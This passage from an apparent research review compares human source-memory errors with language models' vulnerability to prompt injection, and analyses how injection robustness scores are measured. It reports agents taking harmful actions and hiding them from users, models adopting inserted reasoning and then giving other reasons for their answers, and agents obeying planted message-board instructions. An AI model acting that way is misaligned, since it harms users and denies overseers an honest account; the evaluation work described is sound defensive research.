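Source confusion doesn't fully explain the misinformation effect either. Nuest describes a 1989 experiment by Chandler in which people saw one section of a lily pond and later another section of the same pond. At the test, they chose between the original section and a completely new one. The second section wasn't an option, so they couldn't mistake it for the original, but seeing it still made them worse at recognising the original. A source question can help people sort the details they remember, but it can't restore lost ones, so it would be unlikely to repair this kind of damage.

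### Guessing from expectation

When people cannot remember where information came from, they usually guess the source that seems most likely to have produced it. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, studied this with product claims, a useful case because many countries require advertisers to label their messages.

In the first experiment, 122 students read 80 claims about invented brands. Half the claims were credible, such as one about how some glucose tablets had performed in a standardised test, and half were not, such as one that only a certain brand of cornflakes could make breakfast irresistible. A coloured label above each claim attributed it either to an advertisement or to an independent institute for product testing. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so a claim's credibility was unrelated to its source. The students rated how credible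 each claim was, given its content and its source. They then spent about ten minutes memorising digits before taking a surprise test that mixed the 80 claims with 80 new ones.

The labels influenced the students at first. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the credible claims from the testing institute 1.37 on average and those from an advertisement 0.66. At the test, which didn't show the labels, the averages were 0.91 and 0.64, so the gap had shrunk from 0.71 to 0.27. In a second experiment with 111 students, it shrank from 0.49 to 0.09.

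The students also attributed the less credible claims to advertising more often, whatever their real source. This alone doesn't show how much they remembered, because someone who calls an implausible claim an advertisement may remember the label or may be guessing from the content.

### Separating memory from guessing

Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder published a model in 1996 that separates the two. It is a *multinomial* model, which means that it treats each possible answer as the end of one or more chains of mental events and estimates the probability of each event from how often people give each answer. For a claim that appeared as an advertisement, the events are:

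- The person recognises the claim as old, with probability D.
- If they recognise it, they remember its source with probability d and answer correctly.
- If they recognise it but don't remember its source, they guess "advertisement" with probability a.
- If they don't recognise it, they guess that it is old with probability b, and then guess "advertisement" with probability g.

Adding up every chain that ends in the right answer gives

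P("advertisement") = D × d + D × (1 − d) × a + (1 − D) × b × g

Suppose that a credible claim appeared as an advertisement and a person recognises it. They have a probability of 0.3 of remembering the source. Otherwise they guess, and because the claim sounds reasonable, they guess the testing institute with probability 0.7. The probability that they name the wrong source is

(1 − 0.3) × 0.7 = 0.49

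They are right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. If the same claim had come from the testing institute, the same way of guessing would have made them right 79% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79). Their source memory is equally poor in both cases, so a score of 79% can make people seem to remember sources well when much of the score comes from their expectations happening to match the facts.

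The full model has eight unknown probabilities, more than a simple experiment can determine. With two sources and new items, there are three kinds of item and three possible answers to each. The proportions of answers for each kind of item must add up to 1, so the experiment gives only six independent numbers. Researchers therefore assume that some of the probabilities are equal. Bell and colleagues assumed that people are equally good at recognising claims from either source and at identifying new claims as new. They also assumed that people guess the source in the same way whether or not they recognised the claim (a = g). The model with these assumptions fitted their data well.

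The students recognised most of the claims, with estimates of D from 0.74 to 0.83. Their memory for the labels was much worse. The table shows the estimated probability of remembering the source of a recognised claim. The second experiment also included claims without a label.

| Claim and label | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credible, advertisement | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Credible, testing institute | 0.37 | 0.24 |
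| Credible, no label | – | 0.04 |
| Not credible, advertisement | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Not credible, testing institute | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Not credible, no label | – | 0.00 |

The students had taken the labels into account when they rated the claims, but about ten minutes later they had forgotten most of the labels. (Some researchers think this kind of forgetting explains the sleeper effect, in which a message from an untrustworthy source gains influence over time.) The model also confirmed that the students guessed from content, since they were much more likely to guess "advertisement" for a claim that wasn't credible.

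Where the difference between the two labels was statistically significant, the students remembered the testing institute better. The table therefore provides no evidence that people take special care to remember which sources they shouldn't trust. Bell and colleagues suggest that people who are already sceptical of product claims learn more from discovering that a source is trustworthy. In line with this, the students in the second experiment rated claims without a label about as low as advertisements.

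The conditions were favourable in that the students read attentively and took the test soon afterwards. But they had no reason to expect a memory test, and they read 80 short claims in a row about brands that didn't exist. Someone who reads one long article marked as sponsored might remember the label better.

### Where the guesses come from

In Bell and colleagues' experiments, the students guessed from what they already believed about advertising. *The Nature of Knowledge Reliance in Source Guessing* (Wulff, 2020) describes a similar experiment with stereotypes about age. People read statements that a young or an old person would be expected to make, each attributed to one of two speakers. They knew that one speaker was young and the other old, but they didn't learn which was which until after reading. When they couldn't remember who had said something, they tended to choose the speaker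 whose age fitted the statement, although this was right only half the time because each speaker had made the same number of both kinds of statement.

People can also learn what to expect during the experiment. If 75% of the items of one type appear with one source, people who notice this guess that source more often for items of that type. According to the *probability-matching account*, which Wulff reports has support from many studies, people rely on such patterns when they have noticed them and otherwise fall back on stereotypes and general knowledge. The experiments are unusual in making general knowledge useless. Outside the laboratory, an implausible boast about cornflakes probably is an advertisement, so guessing from content is often right.

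Expectations bias guesses toward the expected source, but they may also make unexpected sources easier to remember. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* cites evidence that expectations affect guesses but not the ability to remember a source. However, Schaper, Bayen and Hey (2022), in *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring*, list many experiments in which people remembered unexpected sources better once the analysis had corrected for guessing. For example, people are better at remembering that the shampoo was in the kitchen than that the toothbrush was in the bathroom, probably because the odd combination attracts more attention. If they forget an unexpected source, though, they are more likely to guess wrong than if they forget an expected one.

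People are also poor judges of their own source memory. They predict that they will remember the expected combinations better, so they spend their study time on the unexpected ones. Schaper and colleagues tried to correct this in a study of 144 people by having half of them try to recall each object's location after a delay, before making their prediction. This half no longer expected to remember the expected combinations better, and they chose equal numbers of both kinds to study again. Although they now judged their memory more accurately, their source memory hardly changed.

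### How far to trust the model

In the model, a person either retrieves the source or guesses, and can't have a partial memory, such as a vague impression that the speaker was a man. Huang and Shanks's own experiments suggest that this is too simple. Words gradually became clearer on a screen, and people pressed a button as soon as they could identify one. They identified words faster when they went on to name the source correctly than when they got it wrong. This is a correlation, but it suggests that source judgments are related to how easily people process a word, which varies by degree and makes the word feel familiar.

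A rival approach, *signal detection*, assumes that memories vary in strength and that people judge by whether the evidence seems strong enough. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* (Schütz and Bröder, 2011) compared the two approaches in five experiments and concluded that the multinomial model was at least as valid for measuring these processes. Treating memory as all-or-nothing therefore seems acceptable for estimating how much people guess, even if memory does not actually work that way.

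A low value of d may also mean that a person stored the source but couldn't retrieve it, because standard tests show the item without any reminder of where it came from. In *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021) developed a test that presents the source again to make the stored information easier to retrieve.

### Who said what under mental load

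Police interviewers have to keep track of what several witnesses said while working out what to ask next. *Who Said What?* (Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects memory. In the study, 102 students and university staff acted as interviewers and watched recordings of five women describing the same assault in a nightclub. Each woman gave four details that the others left vague, such as the name of the club. Half the participants only watched and listened, while the other half also had to think of follow-up questions and write them down during the recordings.

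After five minutes of number puzzles, the participants answered 20 multiple-choice questions about these details and said which woman had provided each one. Those who had written questions got 77.2% of the details right, compared with 83.2% for those who had only watched. They named the right witness for 39.7% of the details, compared with 43.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guessing the witness at random would have been right 20% of the time.

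These source scores include details that the participants got wrong. The group with the extra task gave both the right detail and the right witness for 34.4% of the questions, and the other group did so for 38.1%. Dividing by the share of details each group got right gives a witness accuracy of about 45% and 46% for those details, so the extra task seems to have made almost no difference to source memory once a detail was remembered. If people who didn't remember the witness guessed evenly among the five, an accuracy of 45% corresponds to a source memory of roughly 0.31, since 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.2 ≈ 0.45. This is close to the better results for the advertising labels.

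The study doesn't rule out that mental load harms source memory. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 8 points worse under load to 2 points better. The extra task was also fairly mild, since participants rated their workload at 57.6 out of 100 with it and 50.6 without it. Those who had written questions also reported guessing the witness more often (41% of answers, compared with 34%).

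The low scores in both groups are more striking than the small difference between them. Even participants who only had to watch and listen could not say, for more than half of the details they remembered correctly, which of the five witnesses had told them a few minutes earlier. Hanway and colleagues point out that the witnesses were women of similar age telling much the same story, which is when the framework predicts the most confusion. The participants also took no notes, though real interviewers often do.

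## People who know the source or the rule and act against it, compared with models

The interviewers in Hanway and colleagues' study made mistakes because they no longer knew which witness had said what. Two other findings seem closer to what happens when a model registers where an instruction comes from and follows it anyway. In the *sleeper effect*, a message that people have reason to distrust gains influence over time. In *goal neglect*, people can state a rule of their task but don't apply it.

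### A discredited message that gains influence

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues measured the opinions of American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film. The film had a larger effect after nine weeks than after five days. Later experiments paired a persuasive message with a *discounting cue*, a reason to reject the message, such as an untrustworthy author or a note declaring the conclusion false. The cue makes the message less persuasive at first, but if its effect fades faster than the effect of the arguments, people later agree with the message more, without hearing a new argument.

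Studies of the sleeper effect have had mixed results. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called it notoriously hard to obtain or replicate. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets from 24 reports to estimate its size and identify when it occurs. They expressed each change in agreement as d, the later average minus the earlier one, divided by the standard deviation.

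| What people received | Change in agreement (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Message with a reason to accept it | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| Message alone | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.02 |
| Message with a discounting cue | +0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| No message | +0.08 | −0.02 to 0.20 |

People who received a discounting cue agreed slightly more with the message's position later on, but so did people who had never seen the message. So on average there was no *absolute* sleeper effect, which requires a larger rise in agreement than would have happened without the message. There was a *relative* sleeper effect, because discredited messages kept their influence while trusted ones lost some of theirs.

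An absolute effect did appear when the cue came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about the arguments, for example because they read the message more than once or because the topic affected them. In these cases d was about 0.25, enough to move the average person to roughly the 60th percentile of the first measurement. When the cue came after the message but people had less ability or motivation, d was between 0.05 and 0.11. When the cue came first, agreement barely changed. One explanation is that people warned in advance may not take in the arguments at all, whereas a later warning can only suppress arguments people have already absorbed.

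Agreement also rose more when the cue was a note declaring the message false (0.22) than when it was an untrustworthy source (0.02). The notes always came after the message, so the difference may partly reflect the cue's position. Among the experiments that named the untrustworthy source after the message, the rise was 0.09. Kumkale and Albarracín call this increase significant, but its confidence interval, −0.03 to 0.21, includes zero. The evidence is therefore weakest for untrustworthy sources, the case most like a model reading text from a stranger.

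Kumkale and Albarracín also found that the later rise in persuasion was larger when the message had barely persuaded people at first. They infer that the cue must be strong enough to cancel a message that would otherwise persuade. This is plausible, but both the initial persuasion and the later rise are calculated from the first measurement. A group that happens to score low on it will show little initial persuasion and a larger later rise, even if the group's attitudes haven't really changed. They acknowledge that the relation may be a statistical necessity.

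Researchers have offered three explanations for the sleeper effect:

- Forgetting: people lose the source but keep the arguments. Hovland proposed this first.
- Dissociation: people still remember the source but no longer connect it with the message. Hovland and Walter Weiss switched to this account in 1951, after finding that people could still name the untrustworthy sources at the later test.
- Differential decay: the message and the cue act like two messages pushing in opposite directions, and the cue's effect fades faster because it came last. Pratkanis and colleagues proposed this after finding that the effect mostly appeared when the cue followed the message.

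Only eleven of the data sets include how many people could still recall or recognise the cue at the later test. The sleeper effect was larger when fewer people could, which supports the idea that memory for the cue matters. In ten of the eleven, fewer than one person in ten could. However, people almost always had to recall the cue unaided, and someone who can't do that might still recognise it, so these data can't separate forgetting from dissociation.

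The sleeper effect is a doubtful case of acting against what one knows, because by the time people gave their later opinion, most of those tested seem to have been unable to say why they had once doubted the message. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) raises the same worry about warning labels on fake news, since a reader may see the story again, perhaps from a friend, without its label. Goal neglect is a better case, because people can still state the rule they fail to follow.

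### Stating a rule and not applying it

Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, defined goal neglect as disregarding a task requirement that one has understood and remembered. It seems to the person as though the requirement had slipped their mind. Doctors had already described this in patients with damage to the frontal lobe, the part of the brain most involved in controlling behaviour. Duncan and colleagues also found it in some healthy people when a task was new, gave little feedback about errors and made several demands at once.

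They used a *letter-monitoring task*. Arabacı, Cakir and Parris (2024), in *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities*, describe each trial in detail:

1. The screen shows "WATCH LEFT" or "WATCH RIGHT" for one second.
2. After a blank second, ten pairs of characters appear, one pair every 0.4 seconds. Each pair is either two letters or two digits. The person reads aloud the letters on the named side and ignores the digits.
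3. A plus or minus sign flashes in the centre for 0.2 seconds. Plus means "watch right" and minus means "watch left".
4. Three more pairs appear, one of digits and then two of letters.

On half the trials, the sign means that the person should change sides. Someone who ignores it still reads the correct letters on the other half, and so scores about 50%. A trial counts only if the person followed the first instruction, which rules out people who weren't doing the task at all. People with goal neglect often keep reading from the original side after the sign, although they can say what it means both before and after the task.

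In their version, Arabacı and colleagues even put pieces of paper on the monitor to mark which side each sign referred to. They gave 26 young adults 20 minutes of magnetic stimulation over a frontal area involved in working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. Compared with a sham procedure, the stimulation reduced neglect once the analysis adjusted for age and reasoning ability. It also improved scores on a memory task. This fits the idea that neglect comes from failing to keep a goal active, although a general boost to alertness could produce both effects. In *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* (Elisa, Balaguer-Ballester and Parris, 2016), adults who reported more trouble with attention also did worse on a goal-neglect task.

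A different experiment gives an idea of how common neglect is. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) taught 88 adults two tasks with five rules each, and let them start only when they could say how to respond to every kind of display. They counted a rule as neglected if a person responded correctly less than 25% of the time when it applied. People neglected 28% of the rules, and in 65% of those cases they still stated the rule correctly at the end. So for about 18% of all the rules, people could state the rule but rarely followed it.

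Some of these cases may not be neglect in the strict sense. Each display allowed only 2.3 seconds for a response, so the count would include people who tried to apply a rule but were too slow. Scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.57 with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems. The correlation stayed the same when the researchers left out rules that people could not state afterwards, so forgetting doesn't explain the correlation.

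Neglect also depends on how much people learn before they begin. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes a 2008 experiment by Duncan and colleagues in which pairs of digits appeared inside coloured shapes. If the shapes matched in colour or in form but not both, participants pressed a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise they did nothing. One group also learned to add up any digits that appeared without shapes, but the experimenters then told them that no such digits would appear in the main part. Both groups then did the same task, but those who had learned the extra rule were much more likely to neglect one of the other rules. A typical error was to press the key when the shapes matched in both colour and form.

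Duncan and colleagues concluded that the total complexity of the instructions causes neglect. Bhandari and Duncan revised this after dividing each task into two sub-tasks with different displays and adding rules to one or the other. The extra rules increased neglect of other rules in the same sub-task but not of rules in the other one. Neglect also developed over the first few trials and then persisted, so the failure seems to arise when people first turn the instructions into actions, rather than while they listen to them.

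### Inserted reasoning that a model treats as its own

It is harder to study whether models can tell their own thoughts from outside text, because the thoughts researchers can read are also text. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning trace and let the model continue from there. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, for which the models named one particular item more than 99% of the time. The inserted sentence gave either a plausible reason to leave that item out, such as that political propaganda had misused Einstein's name, or an extreme one, such as hatred of humans.

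They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item. An answer counted as disclosure only if it repeated the inserted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision.

| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason (%) | Item still listed, plausible reason (%) | Disclosed extreme reason (%) | Disclosed plausible reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
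| Qwen3-235B | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The inserted sentences clearly changed the answers. When asked to explain, the models often gave a different reason, such as covering more fields of science.

Hao and colleagues report asking a follow-up question for all 30,000 answers, which would include lists that still contained the item. If so, the disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 are too low, because those lists gave the model nothing to disclose. After a plausible reason, it left the item out of 56.4% of its lists, so disclosure in 35.3% of all cases would be about 63% of the cases where the item was missing. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%, so it would still rarely disclose an extreme reason. A model trained to avoid hateful statements might well avoid repeating such a reason even if it correctly represented the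 cause of its answer.

In a small case study, Hao and colleagues put the same sentence, about leaving out an item, in three places. When it was in the user's prompt, the model attributed it to the user. When it was in the system prompt, the model described it as part of the assistant's reasoning section. When it was in the reasoning trace, the model treated leaving the item out as its own decision. These results are suggestive, but a case study can't show how often models do this.

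### Five points of comparison

The table sets these results beside the earlier ones on source judgments in people and models.

| Point | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Cues used to infer source | Sensory detail, context and traces of their own thinking (Garrison and colleagues) | Style and claims about the source, with a smaller effect from the role tag (Ye and colleagues); apparent message boundaries (Edelman and colleagues) |
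| Effect of expectation | Attributed implausible claims to advertising when they had forgotten the label (Bell and colleagues) | One model represented the earliest text as system text, whatever it was (Ye and colleagues) |
| Own thoughts and outside text | Mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse (Garrison and colleagues) | Treated an inserted sentence as its own decision (Hao and colleagues) |
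| Asking about the source | Removed the misinformation effect (Lindsay and Johnson, 1989) | Models named the wrong sender for injections that had fooled them (Edelman and colleagues) |
| Knowing a rule without applying it | Neglected 28% of rules and could still state 65% of those (Duncan and colleagues, 2012) | Gemma broke a language rule every time after eight turns but nearly always detected the violation when asked (Kariyappa and Suh) |

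The closest resemblance is that people and models both seem to judge a source by features that usually go with it, and both make mistakes when those features are misleading. But people mostly judge from memory, whereas a model's role tags are still in its context. Forgetting can explain why the students in Bell and colleagues' study couldn't say which claims were advertisements, but it can't explain a model's role confusion in the same way.

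Expectation also affects people and models differently. Bell and colleagues' students relied on expectation when they had forgotten a label. In Ye and colleagues' test, the correct tag was still present, so the usual position of system text seems to have influenced the model more than the tag did. This contrast is tentative because the test covered only one model.

In the reported errors, people tend to attribute their own thoughts to the outside world, whereas Hao and colleagues' models did the opposite and adopted an outsider's sentence as their own. The two experiments also gave their subjects very different evidence. Garrison and colleagues discuss a proposal that the brain keeps a copy of each command to move or speak, uses it to predict the result, and recognises the result as its own when it matches the prediction. They note that there is no direct evidence of such a mechanism for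 hearing, but people do have at least some record of the work of producing a thought.

A standard language model has no comparable record. Its activations over a passage are the same whether the model wrote the passage or a researcher typed it in, because they depend on the tokens. The inserted sentence was also inside genuine reasoning tags, which falsely labeled it as the model's own reasoning. The model might have detected that the sentence was unlike anything it would write, but nothing else indicated that someone else had written it. This differs from role confusion, where the label is correct. Text in a web page that imitates a model's reasoning is closer to the human error, because a correct label would be available.

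Lindsay and Johnson's source question prevented errors in people. Edelman and colleagues' question mostly exposed errors in models, though it was not intended to change what the models did next. Kariyappa and Suh's reminders did improve models' behaviour, but they were about how instructions rank, not who wrote them. So Lindsay and Johnson's experiment has no real counterpart in models yet.

People and Gemma are strikingly similar on the fifth point, since both could report a rule they were failing to follow, but the details match less well. In the letter-monitoring task, people stay with the first instruction and miss the later one, whereas Gemma followed the latest request and dropped the earlier rule. Human neglect grows with the number of related rules and begins in the first few trials. Gemma's failures increased as the conversation got longer, even though the added turns contained no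 rules of the kind it was breaking. A user was also asking Gemma to break the rule, while no one asked this of people in the goal-neglect experiments.

A person and a model can both break a rule they know, but for different reasons. The person may fail to act on the rule because too many related rules compete with it, while the model may have learned in training to favour the newest request. Both could still state the rule when asked, so being able to state it doesn't show that they share a mechanism.

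Most of the human studies also relied on participants' reports of how far they agreed with a message, what they had seen, or who had told them something, rather than measuring obedience. The goal-neglect tasks did measure actions, but participants were following the experimenter's rules, and no stranger gave them orders. A direct human counterpart to indirect prompt injection would give office workers documents containing requests from people with no authority over them, and count how many requests the workers carried out. Without such a study, the human results are more useful for forming hypotheses about models than as evidence about them.

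### A prediction and how to refute it

The people in Lindsay and Johnson's experiment often had the information they needed to identify a source but didn't use it. If the same is true of models, asking a model who made each request, just before it acts, should reduce its compliance with embedded instructions. This question should work better than one that only draws attention to the requests, and it should not make the model less willing to do what its user asks.

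To test this, researchers could give an agent documents containing embedded requests and, before it acts, add one of three system messages: a neutral one, one asking it to list every request in its context, or one asking it to list every request and say who made it. The two listing messages should be about equally long and appear in the same place, since a new system message close to the answer might improve obedience whatever it says. In further runs, the user would make the same requests, to show whether asking about the source just makes the agent more cautious.

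With compliance near 40% and 400 independent runs per condition, the difference between two conditions would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The runs should use many wordings, because success rates varied widely among Rahman and Kim's paraphrases.

The prediction would fail if asking the model for the source of each request reduced compliance with embedded requests no more than asking it to list the requests did. Any benefit would then come from making the model look for requests. The prediction would also fail if asking for the source reduced compliance with the user's requests as much as with embedded ones.

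Injections that imitate message boundaries are worth testing separately. Models that fall for them tend to name the wrong sender, so the source question should help little. If it helped just as much when the agent named the wrong sender, its benefit on the other injections probably wouldn't come from identifying the source correctly either.

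## What injection robustness scores measure

Testing that prediction would take several versions of every run. Developers usually publish the attack success rate, which is simpler to measure. For the newest models it is often below 1%, but it depends heavily on which attacks the testers include, how many attempts an attacker gets, and what counts as a success.

### Current scores

Many current scores use attacks from public competitions that Gray Swan, a security company, runs with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes one competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

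In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, such as checking email or reviewing code. The attacker controlled one piece of outside text, could read the conversation so far, and knew which harmful action to induce. Real attackers seldom know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its final answer.

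Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 12.8% of submitted attempts but 3.2% of all attempts, and the published rates use all attempts as the denominator.

The choice of attacks matters even more. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model, the success rate against it was 2.5%. On another Gray Swan benchmark, made up of very strong attacks, the success rate was 4.7% for one attempt and 63% within 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

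Newer models do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The test used 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition, chosen because they worked on many models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on a larger set of 1,810 attacks that includes another round of the competition. The table combines results from both cards and takes the figure for Claude Fable 5 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

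| Model | Attacks in the test | Success within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,130 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,130 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | 8.5 |

GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with Claude Opus 5's 2.0% because the two rates come from different test sets. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both, and its rate was seven percentage points higher on the larger set. Another difference is that Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on.

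Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.1, which it calls its most robust model on this benchmark. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections. For the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes the figure in its title from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card. The corresponding failure rates are 0.21% and 2.87%, so Sol's is about fourteen times as high even though both scores are close to 100%.

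### From one attempt to fifteen

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, a 0.2% success rate per attempt against Claude Opus 5 would give a 3.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, but Anthropic reports 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the gap, since even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The gap is wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 3.1% of single attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would succeed about 38% of the time within 15, but the reported figure is 20.0%.

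The formula fails because an agent may resist every attack in one task and be fairly easy to fool in another. More attempts achieve nothing on the first task, and they soon add little on the second because the attacker has probably already succeeded.

Suppose an agent resists every injection attempt in 27 of 28 scenarios and follows 5.6% of attempts in the last one. Its average attack success rate for a single attempt is 5.6%/28 = 0.2%. Within 15 attempts, the attacker has a 58% chance of succeeding in the weak scenario and none in the others, so the average across scenarios is 58%/28 = 2.1%. This is close to Anthropic's figure, though other patterns would fit it too.

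Anthropic found this kind of bunching when an automated attacker called Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Claude Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Overall, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. Shade therefore succeeded in about 15 of its 200 attempts there, or 7.5%. If every scenario had shared the average rate, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about nine of them.

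In a similar test on coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the successes were spread across 13 of 40 scenarios. Nearly equal success rates per attempt can therefore mean that one task in fourteen is vulnerable, or one in three. In the first case, the average understates the risk to a company whose agent does the vulnerable task.

### Perceiving, following and carrying out

Within a single attempt, the agent has to perceive the embedded instruction, decide to follow it, and manage to carry it out. The attack success rate is the product of the three probabilities:

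attack success rate = P(perceived) × P(followed | perceived) × P(carried out | followed)

The middle factor is the *conditional compliance rate*, the share of perceived embedded instructions that the model follows. Instructions that the model follows without any sign of having recognised them must be counted separately, because adding them to the numerator would inflate this rate.

Suppose that testers give two models the same 1,000 embedded instructions, and that both models carry out everything they decide to follow.

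| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions perceived | 400 | 950 |
| Instructions followed | 40 | 38 |
| Attack success rate | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Conditional compliance rate | 10% | 4% |

The models score almost the same on the usual measure. With 1,000 independent trials each, the difference of 0.2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 1.7. But A is two and a half times as likely as B to follow an instruction once it has perceived one. That difference is six percentage points, well outside its margin of error of about three.

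Now suppose A's developer improves how A reads long documents, and A perceives 950 of the instructions. If it still follows 10% of them, it follows 95, and its attack success rate rises from 4.0% to 9.5%. A is no more likely to follow an instruction it perceives, but its earlier rate was low partly because it missed many of the instructions. In Graves's Reverse CAPTCHA, a coding tool caused a similar change by letting models decode hidden instructions.

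However, the 550 newly perceived instructions may differ from the first 400. If they are subtler, A might follow more of them because they don't look like attacks, or fewer because they look unimportant. A's 10% and B's 4% are not quite comparable, since each rate covers a different set of instructions. Testers should also compare the two models on the instructions that both perceived.

The last factor can hide a weakness in the same way. *WASP* (Evtimov et al., 2025), a benchmark for agents that use websites, found that agents often began to follow an injection but failed to finish the attacker's task, which it called "security by incompetence". An agent that starts to follow 20% of injections and completes 15% of those has an attack success rate of 3%. If a more capable successor also starts to follow 20% but completes 90% of those, its rate is 18%.

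The competition also required attacks to be concealed, which adds a fourth factor. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and a judge found that its final answer concealed the action in about 53% of those, giving the reported 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions met the concealment requirement. Dividing its reported 0.5% by that share suggests that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. When the action was not concealed, the user could have learned about it, but possibly too late to undo it.

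OpenAI publishes one result that comes close to a conditional rate. Agents doing a browsing task could find a message board with instructions to take actions such as disclosing private information. OpenAI reports the agents' behavior only for the runs in which they found the board.

| Model | Tried to communicate on the board (%) | Took the unauthorised action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 | 52 |
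| GPT-6 Sol | 26 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6 Luna found the board in 76% of runs, and the other models found it in at least 96%. If Luna had misbehaved on the board, its misbehaviour rate over all runs would have been about a quarter lower than its rate over the runs where it found the board. A model that finds the board may not perceive whose instructions it contains, but GPT-6 Astra's result is still much more informative than a zero from an agent that never opened the page. OpenAI designed the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't indicate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

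### A test that separates the factors

Suppose testers want to know whether an email assistant will send a confidential file because a supplier's email asks for it. They could run the assistant on four versions of the task.

| Run | What the assistant receives | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The email with the unauthorised request | Overall attack success |
| Perception | The same email, with a question asking for every request in it and who made each one | Whether the model can find the request and its source |
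| Harmless match | A harmless request of the same length, in the same place and format, which the user has told the assistant to act on | Whether the model notices and carries out a request placed there |
| Legitimate request | An email with similar wording, asking for something the user wants the assistant to provide | Whether the model declines everything of this kind |

Testers need to ask the perception question in a separate run because asking it can change what the model does next. Kariyappa and Suh's reminders cut failures sharply, and asking an assistant to list the requests in an email could have a similar effect.

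When testers ask the question in a separate run, they can't tell whether the model perceived the request on the occasion when it obeyed. They have to repeat both runs many times for each email and compare the rates. Asking can also alert the model to an instruction it might otherwise have overlooked. If model A finds 800 of the 1,000 instructions when asked but perceives only 400 while working, dividing the 40 it obeys by 800 gives a conditional compliance rate of 5% instead of the true 10%. A rate calculated this way is therefore usually a lower bound. For open models, a linear probe on the original run could bring the estimate closer to the true rate, if the probe detects more than typical attack wording.

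The harmless match is a useful check because it removes the main reason to refuse. If the assistant ignores a request that its user has told it to act on, it probably missed the request or couldn't carry it out. The match should need the same tools and about as many steps as the attack, so that it also tests whether the assistant can carry out a task like the attack. The match also helps when an injection includes instructions for answering questions about it, as some of Edelman and colleagues' did, because a harmless request contains nothing that would distort the answer. But the user's permission makes the assistant look harder for requests, so this check too will overestimate what the assistant notices unprompted.

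In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), Egor Zverev and colleagues put the same short instruction either among a model's instructions or in the data it had to process. They then checked the output for a word that would appear only if the model had carried out the instruction. Their separation score counts only the instructions that the model carried out when they were among its instructions, and is the share of these that it didn't carry out when they were in the data. This excludes instructions that the model can't execute at all. The score doesn't show whether the model perceived the instruction in the data, so a model that skims its documents can still earn a high score.

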